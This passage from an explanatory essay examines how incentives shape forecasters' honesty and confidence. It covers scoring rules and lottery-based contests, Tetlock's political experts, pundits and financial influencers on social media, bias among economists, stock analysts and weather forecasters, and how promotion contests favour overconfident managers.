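The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to her own score. With no extra reward for finishing first, forecasters again do best by reporting honestly. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and paying one person costs less and avoids some legal complications. The organizer also has to choose a proper scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) contains a proof that the rule used by Good Judgment Open and several similar platforms was not proper.

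An organizer can also reward relative performance without encouraging exaggeration. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose paying each forecaster the difference between her score and the average score of the others. She cannot affect the others' scores, so she does best by maximizing her own, which requires honest forecasts. However, these payments add up to zero, so some forecasters lose money unless the organizer subsidizes them. Lichtendahl and Winkler propose joint scoring rules, which give forecasters a reason to cooperate by having them share business.

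Organizers who want to keep the single prize can ask more questions, which reduces the role of luck. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every event a 70% chance and her rival gives every event 90%. She has the better total score if fewer than 80% of the events happen, since 80% is halfway between the two forecasts. With one event, she wins 30% of the time. With ten independent events, she wins about 73% of the time, and with a hundred, she wins about 99% of the time.

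She can do better than by being honest, though, if she copies most of her rival's exaggeration, which makes it harder for him to win by luck. If she said 89% for every event in the ten-event contest, she would win unless nine or ten of the events happened, and her chance of winning would rise from 73% to 85%. With a hundred events, copying him this way would raise her chance by only about one percentage point.

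Exaggerating can also help a forecaster beat an equally good rival. If the two give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100, the last question decides the contest. If the event in that question has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 71% has a 70% chance of beating a forecast of 70%.

The extra questions also have to be about separate events. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest rule can reliably find the best forecaster if either all the events happen or none do. For example, a hundred questions about which banks will survive the same crisis may be little better than one. An organizer who cares about what happens in ten years also cannot score many forecasts before then.

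### A lottery that favors accurate forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that awards a single prize and makes honesty the best strategy. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. It gives every forecaster a lottery ticket and adjusts the chance of winning according to how well she did. With n forecasters and one event, each one's chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

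The score comes from a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, such as one minus the Brier score. In the rain example, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.79, and one who says 100% expects 0.70. If both forecasters are honest, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. If one says 100% while the other stays honest, her chance falls to 45.5%.

The proof uses Kilgour and Gerchak's idea. A forecaster controls only her own score in the formula, so honesty gives her the best chance of winning whatever the others report, even if she thinks they know more than she does. The formula also gives a valid lottery. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so no chance can be negative, and every point that one forecaster gains is taken from the others, so the chances add up to one.

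If each forecaster's chance of winning equaled her share of the total score, forecasters would have a reason to shift their reports toward the less likely outcome. The total differs between outcomes, so a given score is a larger share of it when everyone else has done badly.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest only names a winner for each outcome of the events, so it has a finite number of possible results. But a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must lead to the same results as the honest one. Exaggerating doesn't always help in such a contest, though. If the same person won every time, for example, nobody would have a reason to lie or to be honest.

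Under ELF, the best forecaster often loses. A forecaster who correctly says 70% has only a 52% chance of beating a rival who says 90%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other rule that rewards honesty can do better under some mild conditions. In larger contests under ELF, no forecaster's chance of winning can be more than twice what it would be in a random draw. The best of a thousand forecasters would have at most a 1 in 500 chance.

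With many independent questions, the organizer can instead hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they also believe the questions are unrelated. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take many questions. With a 52% chance in each lottery, the better of two forecasters would win about 66% of contests with a hundred questions, and would need about 1,700 questions to win 95% of them. Under the ordinary rule, the better forecaster would win 99% of contests with a hundred questions if both forecasters kept the same reports, but that rule gives them reasons to change them.

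A newer approach avoids the lottery by scoring forecasters against the combined forecast of the most accurate entrants instead of the actual outcome. In the rain example, if the combined forecast is 70%, someone who says 70% beats someone who says 100% whether or not it rains. In its simplest form, though, this approach would penalize the forecaster an organizer should most want to hear from, one who knew something the others had missed.

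None of these rules can help if forecasters care more about attention than about the prize. If an organizer awards the prize by lottery but publishes everyone's scores, forecasters who want to top the list still have the same reason to exaggerate.

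## What audiences reward in pundits

Pundits, who comment and make predictions in the media, depend on attention for their living. They aren't paid under a scoring rule, and few people in the audience keep a record of their predictions. If audiences like certainty, pundits have a reason to sound sure even when there is no prize to win. If the surest pundits are also the least accurate, audiences who prefer them get worse forecasts.

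### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested political experts for about two decades and reported the results in *Expert political judgment* (2005). According to *the dismal performance* (2010), he recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. He asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and Quebec would leave Canada.

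A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change, and the experts rated how likely each was. Tetlock collected 82,361 of these ratings, which is about 27,500 answers if each covered three outcomes. He scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, meaning how well they told likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

The experts did barely better than random guessing. They did better than undergraduates but about as well as professionals from other fields, according to a review by CXO Advisory. They also overestimated how likely the status quo was to change.

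Good forecasters differed from bad ones mainly in how they reasoned, and little in their experience or specialist knowledge. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Sharon Begley writes in *why pundits get things wrong* that hedgehogs apply one idea everywhere and dismiss opposing views, while foxes weigh competing views and distrust big ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book of the same name.

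Foxes were also less famous. Tetlock found that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent in the media (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If both traits follow bell curves, about 59% of the less balanced half of experts would be in the more prominent half. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* also quotes Tetlock as writing that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than obscure ones.

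### Why famous experts might be overconfident

Fame could cause overconfidence. An expert who appears on television every week may learn which answers get them invited back, or may come to believe a position after defending it many times. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe their positions after 15 minutes of preparation.

Overconfidence could also cause fame. Tetlock thinks that overconfident experts may be more quotable, which would lead the media to select them, and that they may also seek out more attention.

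Fame and overconfidence could also both come from the hedgehog style. As Swedroe describes this view in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, the reasoning that makes hedgehogs inaccurate also produces the tight, simple stories that hold an audience. A producer who cared about good stories but not about confidence would then still book overconfident guests. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the link between fame and overconfidence is weak. If balanced reasoning were the only thing connecting them, their correlation would be about 0.28 × 0.37, or 0.10.

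Tetlock concluded that overconfidence and media attention surely cause each other. His correlations fit that conclusion but cannot establish it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to score experts both before and after they became famous. Fame could not have caused any overconfidence they already showed in the earlier scores.

Critics have mostly attacked a different part of the study, its low rating of experts. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock deliberately asked hard, controversial questions and left out those that experts would have found dumb. *The trouble with experts* (2010) similarly argues that his methods greatly underestimate the value of expert opinion. Both objections matter to whether people should listen to experts at all, but they weaken the comparison between famous and obscure experts less, since leaving out easy questions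 should lower everyone's score.

### Measuring confidence by verbs

Editors and producers decided which of Tetlock's experts reached the public, so the experts' fame may reflect the media's preferences rather than the audience's. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) tried to separate the two by using Twitter, where people choose whom to follow.

The researchers studied baseball because a game has a clear result on a known date, whereas a pundit whose stock tip fails can always ask for more time. Starting a week before the 2012 playoffs, they collected every tweet that mentioned a team's name, nickname or city, more than a billion in all. They then used software to find predictions by their sentence patterns, such as one team's name followed by "will", a verb of winning and another team's name, and to reject sentences with "not" or "won't". This left about 1.6 million predictions.

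Smith and Wooten scored confidence using an existing ranking of verbs by strength. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident, but "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. Among people who claimed sports expertise in their profiles, they classed those with verified Twitter accounts as professionals and the rest as amateurs. Twitter verified people who were well known from television, radio or newspapers. Smith and Wooten estimated how the number of followers varied with confidence and accuracy, adjusting for the age of the account, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with others.

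| | Always confident | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | almost 17% more followers | 3.5% more |
| Amateurs | almost 20% more followers | 7% more |

Smith and Wooten point out that pundits have more control over how confident they sound than over whether they are right, which gives them good reason to work on sounding confident. They also conclude that the demand for confidence comes from audiences. Amateurs have no network or newspaper telling them how to talk, yet the more confident ones also tended to have larger followings.

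### What the Twitter figures can support

The six verified accounts that Smith and Wooten list as a sample were right between 15% and 41% of the time, and between 11% and 53% of their predictions were confident. "Always right" and "always confident" are therefore both extrapolations. If the percentages in the table describe a move from never to always, the gap between the most and least confident of the six would correspond to about 7% more followers, and the gap between the most and least accurate to about 1% more. The difference for confidence is still larger, but both are small.

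The accuracy figures are also strange. The six accounts were right on only about 41 of 131 predictions, while tossing a coin should pick the winner of a baseball game about half the time. The accounts may have had bad luck, since several could have backed the same losing team. The software may also have misread jokes, headlines or quotations as predictions.

Errors like these would make accuracy look less valuable than it is, and so would the small number of predictions per account. Suppose pundits' true accuracy varies by about 5 percentage points around 50%. One of the six accounts made 13 predictions. Over that many, luck alone would move the score by about 14 points. With so few predictions, only about a ninth of the variation in scores would reflect skill, so a simple regression would show only about a ninth of the true connection between skill and followers. Correcting for this could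 raise the 3.5% to 30% or more, above the figure for confidence. The confidence figure would need correcting too, but probably by less, because pundits differ more in how they talk than in how well they can predict baseball.

Timing is another problem. Many of the accounts were about three years old, but the predictions came from a single postseason, so most followers must have arrived before the predictions and cannot have been responding to them. At best, the predictions indicate how an account usually talks and how often it is usually right. People may also start using stronger language once they have a large following to entertain.

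A strong verb like "destroy" describes the margin of victory as much as the chance of it, and a fan may use it out of enthusiasm. Smith and Wooten acknowledge that they measured how confident pundits sounded and could not tell how sure they were, so their data cannot show overprecision the way Tetlock's can. Gaertig and Simmons's later experiments suggest that people accept uncertain advice if the advisor seems confident, which challenges Smith and Wooten's starting idea that people dislike uncertainty. Followers may simply have found the stronger tweets more fun.

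The comparison with amateurs shows that confidence can go with popularity without a network's help, but networks may still contribute. If television hires only people who already sound sure, it influences who becomes a professional, and a comparison among professionals will miss that influence. Amateurs may also copy the style they see on television, perhaps hoping to be hired, and audiences may have learned from television what an expert sounds like.

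### Financial influencers

Stock tips allow a better test of skill than a few weeks of baseball, because a researcher can calculate what a follower would have earned. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finfluencers* with 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They compared each stock's return over the 20 trading days after a post with the return predicted by its exposure to general market risks, and used a statistical model to separate skill from luck.

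They estimate that 28% of the posters had skill, 17% had none, and 55% had what they call negative skill, meaning their advice tended to lose money. Following the skilled group earned up to 2.6% a month above expectations, and following the group with negative skill lost 2.3%. Yet the skilled posters had fewer followers. They also posted less often and were more often neutral, while the others were persistently too optimistic.

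This is stronger evidence than Smith and Wooten's that audiences fail to reward accuracy. It is less informative about confidence, because an optimistic post isn't necessarily a confident one. In the 2023 version, Kakhbod and colleagues attributed the pattern to people following others like themselves, but in the 2024 version they emphasize engagement. *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), an account by the Swiss Finance Institute, suggests that frequent, entertaining engagement mattered most for popularity. Pundits who post constantly may therefore become popular even if they sound no surer than anyone else.

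Most of these people also had little influence. They averaged about 1,000 followers, but half had ten or fewer. Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen studied larger accounts, examining about 46,000 videos from 231 YouTube channels with at least 10,000 subscribers each. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?*, the median portfolio built from a channel's recommendations did 43 percentage points worse over a year than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The number of subscribers did not predict performance in either direction, so popularity may not help investors choose among larger accounts. The influencers tended to recommend assets that had already risen in price, which makes a video more exciting but is a poor way to invest.

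In *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) measured how sure influencers sounded, which none of the studies above did. Five annotators watched 288 videos from 22 YouTube channels and rated the conviction behind each stock recommendation from 1 to 3, judging by tone, facial expression and delivery. Galarnyk and colleagues had suggested that poorly performing influencers might keep their audiences by showing more conviction. But high-conviction recommendations did better than low-conviction ones, though they still trailed the S&P 500.

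Confident recommendations therefore tended to do better than less confident ones, but worse than an index fund. This does not mean that the most confident influencers were the best, since each influencer may have been more confident about their own better picks.

Influencers also choose which opinions to publish. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) treats each post as a selective disclosure, made partly to attract attention. Someone with strong views on two stocks and weak views on twenty may post only about the two, and would then look very confident without exaggerating anything. The paper tries to fill in the missing opinions by putting fixed daily questions to language models that imitate each influencer, but the answers reflect the influencer's public persona and may not match private beliefs.

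### Uncertain posts get more replies

Two recent studies of Twitter (now X) seem to contradict the idea that certainty attracts attention. Soufan (2026), in *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse*, used a list of words and phrases to sort 16,695 posts about Lebanon into certain and uncertain. The uncertain posts received about 25% more total likes, reposts and replies, after adjusting for length, links and whether the account was verified.

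In *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X*, Soufan then repeated the analysis with 2,258 English posts from April 2026 on interest rates, inflation and elections. Uncertain posts averaged 6.6 replies and certain ones 3.7, but average likes were almost the same, at 65 and 63. After adjustment, uncertain posts had about 13% more replies, and the difference in total engagement could have been due to chance (p = 0.094).

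These results give reason to doubt that hedging always reduces the attention a pundit gets, but they do not show that audiences like modest forecasters. Soufan's list counted questions and words like "reportedly" as signs of uncertainty, but a post that asks who is responsible for a crisis invites answers and may not contain a forecast. When a native speaker checked a sample of the Arabic posts, fewer than half of those the software had labeled uncertain actually were. Neither analysis adjusted for how many followers an account had, which strongly affects how many people can reply. A reply may also be an insult, and a reader who replies once may not return.

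### When accuracy draws an audience

Some forecasters have become famous for being right. The statistician Nate Silver correctly called 49 of the 50 states in the 2008 presidential election and all 35 Senate races. Before the 2012 election he gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of winning, well short of certainty. When a television pundit criticized the forecast, Silver publicly offered to bet $1,000 on it. Many of the states were easy to call, but he had made enough predictions for people to judge him on more than one lucky guess. Smith and Wooten note that the public treats pundits like him as outliers.

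PunditTracker, a website that graded 120 well-known pundits, gave an A+ to the economist Nouriel Roubini, who predicted the collapse of the American housing market and the recession that followed. It gave an F to Jim Cramer, the popular television host who told viewers that the bank Bear Stearns was fine a week before it collapsed. The grades were based on accuracy, with extra credit for unlikely predictions that came true. They did not measure how sure the pundits were, so they cannot show which pundits were overconfident.

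Audiences that try to reward accuracy can end up rewarding bold predictions that came true by luck. Suppose 200 pundits each predict a different event that has a 5% chance of happening. About ten will be right, and the public may remember those ten and forget the rest. If none of the 200 has any special insight, the ten are no more likely than the others to be right next time.

Complete track records would help if people used them. Kakhbod and colleagues find that skill on StockTwits is partly visible from how people post, yet users overlook or ignore the signs. In simulations with their model, followers shifted toward better advisors when the platform tracked quality and made it easier to see. That result depends on the model's assumptions about what followers want, and people who follow a pundit for entertainment may stay even after seeing a poor record.

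## Economists, analysts and weather forecasters under market pressure

Few people record pundits' predictions, but surveys and databases have stored economists' and stock analysts' forecasts for decades, and anyone can check a weather forecast the next day. Forecasters in these fields also have different incentives. Some economists need publicity, young analysts need to keep their jobs, and official weather forecasters have no customers to lose. Comparing them gives some idea of which incentives lead to which errors.

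### Bold, optimistic and overprecise forecasts

Most of these records contain a single number for each forecast, so they don't show how certain the forecaster was. Suppose the consensus, or average published forecast, is that the economy will grow by 2% next year. An economist who forecasts 4% is bold, meaning far from the consensus, but she may be honest about her uncertainty if she adds that anything from 1% to 7% is quite possible. A colleague who forecasts 2% and is certain that growth will be between 1.9% and 2.1% isn't bold, but is almost certainly overprecise. Someone who forecasts half a point too much growth every year is optimistic, whatever range he gives.

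Researchers can measure boldness as soon as the other forecasts are in. Measuring optimism properly takes years of outcomes, although studies of analysts often check only whether someone's forecasts are above the consensus. Researchers can measure overprecision directly only if forecasters state a range or a probability. Boldness may be a sign of overprecision, because an economist who trusts her own information too much will stray too far from the consensus, but an economist who wants press coverage will do the same.

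### Economists who need publicity

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and serve two kinds of customer. Intensive users monitor accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever was most accurate last time.

Suppose 100 economists agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If only the occasional users matter, and the economists who name the right figure share those users' business, 40 economists will forecast 2%, 20 each will forecast 1% and 3%, and 10 each will forecast 0% and 4%, even though they all still agree on the odds. Nobody can gain by switching, because a less likely figure has proportionately fewer economists to share the business if it proves right.

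Intensive users reward economists for being close year after year, which pulls forecasts back toward 2%. The boldest forecasts should therefore come from firms that depend most on publicity. Laster and colleagues tested this with 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a widely used survey. They grouped the forecasters by six types of employer. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, which have good reason to want accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, tended to be bolder.

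This comparison can't show that publicity caused the boldness, since an economist with unusual views may leave a bank to work alone. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists became bolder and less accurate as they grew older and more established.

Lamont studied Business Week's year-end forecasts for 1971 to 1992, made by 118 economists and 15 statistical models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). For each extra ten years of experience, economists' growth forecasts were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little, but 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names moved much further from the consensus. Lamont attributes this to owners' stronger desire for publicity. Owners also have no boss to talk them out of an odd forecast,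 and some may have started a firm because they were already sure the consensus was wrong. Eleven people are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Extra boldness of this size may barely reduce a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose the consensus typically misses growth by 1.5 points, and an economist's departures from it contain no useful information. If her typical departure grows from 0.5 to 0.72 points, her typical error rises only from 1.58 to 1.66 points. A client would need many years to detect that loss of accuracy, but a reporter looking for an unusual forecast will see the extra boldness immediately.

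*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated an early version of Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and got results that contradicted his. It attributes the conflict to a methodological difference between the surveys. One difference that could matter is that Business Week publishes forecasts under economists' names, while the Philadelphia survey releases individual forecasts without names. An economist who makes bold forecasts to attract attention has no reason to make them anonymously. If economists instead became more attached to their own views with age, they should have become bolder in both surveys.

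### Analysts whose employers want to sell shares

Hong, Kubik and Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts at brokerage houses were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. Even when accuracy was equal, bold forecasts put inexperienced analysts' jobs at greater risk, and these analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

This fits the theory that forecasters who do not yet know how good they are protect their reputations by herding. Being wrong along with everyone else does less damage to a young analyst's reputation than being wrong alone. Inexperienced analysts may also stay near the consensus because they have less private information, but that would not explain why employers punished boldness among equally accurate analysts.

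Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), compared analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job changes. More accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage house. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes.

Some brokerage houses also underwrite shares, which means they help companies sell them to investors. When analysts covered a stock that their own house had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same was true during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Optimism mattered more when the employer had shares to sell, which is hard to explain if optimistic analysts did well only because a cheerful personality helps in any job.

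Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, help separate these incentives from plain overconfidence. They found that analysts generally gave their private information too much weight, as overconfident people would, but did so more when their forecast was above the consensus. When it was below, they overweighted private information less and sometimes underweighted it.

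Suppose the consensus is earnings of $2.00 a share and an honest analyst would weight the consensus and her private estimate equally. If her estimate is $2.40, she should forecast $2.20, but weighting it 60% raises the forecast to $2.24. If her estimate is $1.60, she should forecast $1.80, but weighting it only 40% raises the forecast to $1.84. Both distortions make the company look better. An analyst who only trusted her own estimate too much would have forecast less than $1.80 in the second case. Chen and Jiang also found larger distortions when analysts had more to gain from them, so incentives probably explain at least part of the pattern.

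### Overprecision in an anonymous survey

Evidence from economists' single-number forecasts is more open to dispute. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, which could mean that they trust their own information too much or that they are behaving strategically. Federal Reserve Board economists Eva and Winkler doubt many of the reported biases, because patterns in past errors often fail to predict later ones.

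Economists in the Philadelphia survey divide 100% of probability among ranges, such as growth of 1 to 2% or 2 to 3%, which allows a more direct test of overprecision. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968. On average, economists were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time.

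The forecasters showed little sign of optimism. Campbell and Moore split the data into two halves and gave priority to results that appeared in both, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, so experience did not make them less overprecise.

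*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, gives a more mixed picture of the same survey. Del Negro and his coauthors divided economists' squared errors by the variance they had implicitly predicted. The ratio should average one, but for forecasts one to two years ahead it was between two and four, so economists understated their uncertainty. If the ratio applied uniformly and errors were normally distributed, a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it about 76% of the time at a ratio of two and about 59% at a ratio of four.

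For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average ratio was below one, meaning economists were too cautious. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, cites earlier evidence of the same caution, including in inflation forecasts by the central banks of Britain, Brazil, Hungary and Sweden. Evidence of overprecision at longer horizons is weaker for inflation than for growth, because Del Negro's margins of error for inflation always included a ratio of one.

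These results are hard to reconcile with a 23% success rate. The survey asks about both the current year and the next. Suppose half the forecasts were about the current year, and economists were right about those at least 53% of the time, as they should have been if they were not overprecise. Their overall success rate would then be at least 26.5%, even if every forecast for the next year had failed. The studies must therefore differ in which forecasts they include or what they count as correct. Misdated forecasts may explain part of the difference. Clements leaves out the 1970s partly because it is unclear which year many of the forecasts were about, and matching a forecast to the wrong year would make it seem less accurate than it was. The 30-point gap that Campbell and Moore report is therefore less certain than the finding that economists are overprecise about growth more than a year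 ahead.

Economists could not have won clients by giving the survey a narrow range, because the public data identify them only by number. According to *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), one number can cover several people at a company, and someone who changes jobs can have several numbers. Overprecision can therefore arise even when forecasters cannot use the forecasts in question to compete for attention. This agrees with Moore and Healy's quiz experiment.

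But the survey can't rule out an effect of competition. Its participants forecast for a living, so they may submit the same numbers they give clients, or be used to sounding certain at work. Carelessness could also contribute. Clements points out that probabilities take effort to revise and get less attention than headline forecasts. When an economist's probabilities and headline forecast were inconsistent, the probabilities were generally the inaccurate part. To measure the effect of publicity, the Philadelphia Fed could tell a random half of its participants that it would publish their probabilities under their names.

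### Why experience may not correct the error

German data suggest that financial professionals respond to their mistakes, but not enough to correct their overconfidence. Merkle and Schreiber (2024), in *Learning to be overprecise*, studied more than 40,000 forecasts from the ZEW Financial Market Survey, in which participants give a range for the German stock index six months ahead. Individuals widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a success. Over 20 years, however, participants' ranges remained too narrow, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning.

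A forecaster who adjusts her ranges in the right direction after each outcome can still end up overconfident. Suppose she wants her ranges to contain the outcome 90% of the time. If she narrows them by 5% after each success and widens them by 10% after each miss, she will settle at a success rate of only about 65%. At a 90% success rate, she would have nine successes for every miss, so she would have to widen her ranges by almost 60% after each miss to undo the narrowing.

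Merkle and Schreiber found that self-attribution bias explained their data better than a model of rational learning. People with this bias credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck. A forecaster who thinks a miss was bad luck has little reason to widen the range in her next forecast.

### Weather forecasters and the chance of rain

A weather forecaster who makes daily rain forecasts gets 365 results a year, far more feedback than an economist gets from forecasting annual growth once a year. Suppose the weather forecaster is 90% sure of the forecast on 100 days and is right on only 75 of them. Luck would typically shift the number of correct forecasts by about three, so a shortfall of 15 is clear evidence of overconfidence. An economist making one such forecast a year would need a century to collect as much evidence.

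*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes weather forecasters as particularly well calibrated and says that the frequency and kind of feedback affect overconfidence. It says incentives are likely to matter too, and gives the example of the Good Judgment Project, whose members were exceptionally well calibrated and attributed this partly to how they had structured their situation and incentives. Forecasters can evidently compete and still be well calibrated, at least when they answer many questions and train for accuracy.

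Official weather forecasters get fast feedback and have little reason to please customers, so we can't tell from their record alone which matters more. Commercial forecasters get the same fast feedback but need an audience. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked The Weather Channel's rain forecasts at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a small chance of rain, it rained less often than forecast.

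Viewers' reactions could explain this. Suppose there is a 5% chance of rain, and people carry an umbrella only if the forecast is at least 20%. If the channel says 5%, its viewers will get soaked on five such days in a hundred and blame the forecast. If it says 20%, they will carry an umbrella needlessly on the other 95 days, but may hardly mind. The channel gains by exaggerating the chance of rain if it loses more than 19 times as much goodwill from each soaking as from each needless umbrella. This motive is plausible but not proven, as Bickel and Kim point instead to the channel's forecasting procedure.

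A channel that forecasts a 20% chance of rain when the evidence supports 5% is underconfident, because it gives a dry day an 80% chance instead of 95%. The financial advisor makes the opposite error when he says 95% instead of 70%. Whether a market encourages overconfidence depends on which mistakes customers notice and how much they mind them.

### Which rewards produce boldness, herding or calibration

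| Forecasters | What matters to them or their employer | Pattern in their forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent economists | Publicity | Boldness |
| Inexperienced stock analysts | Keeping the job | Herding |
| Analysts whose employer underwrites the stock | Selling the shares | Pressure toward optimism |
| Official weather forecasters | Accuracy, with daily feedback | Good calibration |
| Commercial weather forecasters | Avoiding complaints about unexpected rain | Small chances of rain overstated |

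The first two rows may differ because the forecasters face different rewards for success and penalties for failure. A bold forecast with a one-in-ten chance of coming true is worth making if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. An independent economist who correctly predicts a recession may get years of publicity, and few people will remember his earlier false alarms. A new analyst gains less from one success and may lose her job after one failure, so she is better off staying near the consensus.

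An employer who wants calibrated forecasts should therefore avoid rewarding rare successes or punishing lone failures, and should give forecasters frequent feedback on their stated probabilities. The weather record supports this advice, but rain is easier to forecast a day ahead than growth is a year ahead, so the same methods may work less well for economists. The studies by Lamont and by Laster and colleagues don't show that publicity makes economists overprecise. They analyzed single-number forecasts, so a bold economist in their data may have privately known how likely he was to be wrong.

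## How promotion contests select overconfident people

The brokerage houses that Hong and Kubik studied had shares to sell, so they had a reason to favor optimistic analysts. But a firm that doesn't favor confidence can still fill its senior posts with overconfident people, even if no one becomes more overconfident as they rise. This happens when overconfident managers take bigger risks and the firm promotes the managers with the best results.

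An overprecise manager may well take bigger risks, because she expects a project's outcome to fall within too narrow a range. She will accept projects that an equally able colleague turns down as too risky. Even if those projects do no better or worse on average, they will produce more big successes and more big failures, and the firm promotes the managers who had the big successes.

### How the cutoff changes who gets promoted

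Suppose a firm's managers are all equally able and 20% of them are overconfident. Both groups' results average 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ordinary managers and 2 for overconfident ones. The table shows who wins promotion if the firm promotes everyone above a certain result.

| Cutoff | Ordinary managers who pass | Overconfident managers who pass | Overconfident share of those promoted |
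|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 93% |

With a cutoff of 2, the firm promotes about 5% of its managers, and nearly two thirds of those are overconfident. With a cutoff of 0, the overconfident share is the same among promoted managers as among all managers. With a cutoff of −1, the firm promotes most people and passes over only those who have done badly, so overconfident managers are slightly less likely than their colleagues to be promoted. Promotion therefore favors risk-takers only when few people are promoted.

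If the firm held a second round among the people it had just promoted, again with a cutoff of 2, about 92% of the winners would be overconfident. Even if the overconfident managers were worse at their jobs, with results averaging −0.5 instead of 0, they would still make up about 54% of those above 2 in the first round.

Judging managers on more results reduces the share of overconfident people among those promoted only if managers differ in ability. If they are equally able, averaging nine projects divides both standard deviations by three, so overconfident managers would still make up 64% of the top 5%. If ability also varied with a standard deviation of 1, their share would fall from about 48% after one project to 28% after nine.

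Selection can also begin before the contest, when people decide whether to enter. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models contests in which extra effort raises a player's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and finds that overconfident players can deter rational ones from entering. If this deterrence raised the overconfident share of candidates from 20% to 40%, the overconfident share of those promoted at a cutoff of 2 would rise from 64% to 82%.

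In these calculations, each person's overconfidence stays the same, but winning might change it. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026), in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, model a newcomer who is unsure of his own ability and overrates it. They find that an early win makes him more overconfident if he probably has low ability, and less overconfident otherwise. For example, suppose talented people are twice as likely to win as untalented ones. If a newcomer has a 10% chance of being talented but thinks it is 20%, a win raises the true chance to 18% and his estimate to 33%, so his error grows from 10 points to 15. If the true chance is 60% and he thinks it is 70%, a win raises the true chance to 75% and his estimate to 82%, so his error shrinks from 10 points to 7.

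### A board that promotes overconfident managers on purpose

*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) applies this mechanism to the choice of a chief executive. The managers in its model dislike risk, but the overconfident ones underestimate it and so choose riskier projects. The board judges the managers' ability from their projects' results and promotes the one who seems most able. The new chief executive then decides how much to find out about possible investments and which ones to make, and the board can fire a chief executive who turns out to be unsuitable.

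This board tries to maximize the firm's value and understands the role of luck, yet it still promotes overconfident managers more often than rational ones. Suppose, as before, that ability has a standard deviation of 1, and that luck in results has a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary managers and 2 for overconfident ones. A board that knows this but not which managers are overconfident should draw the following conclusions from a single result.

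| Manager's result | Chance that the manager is overconfident | Best estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.16 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.19 |

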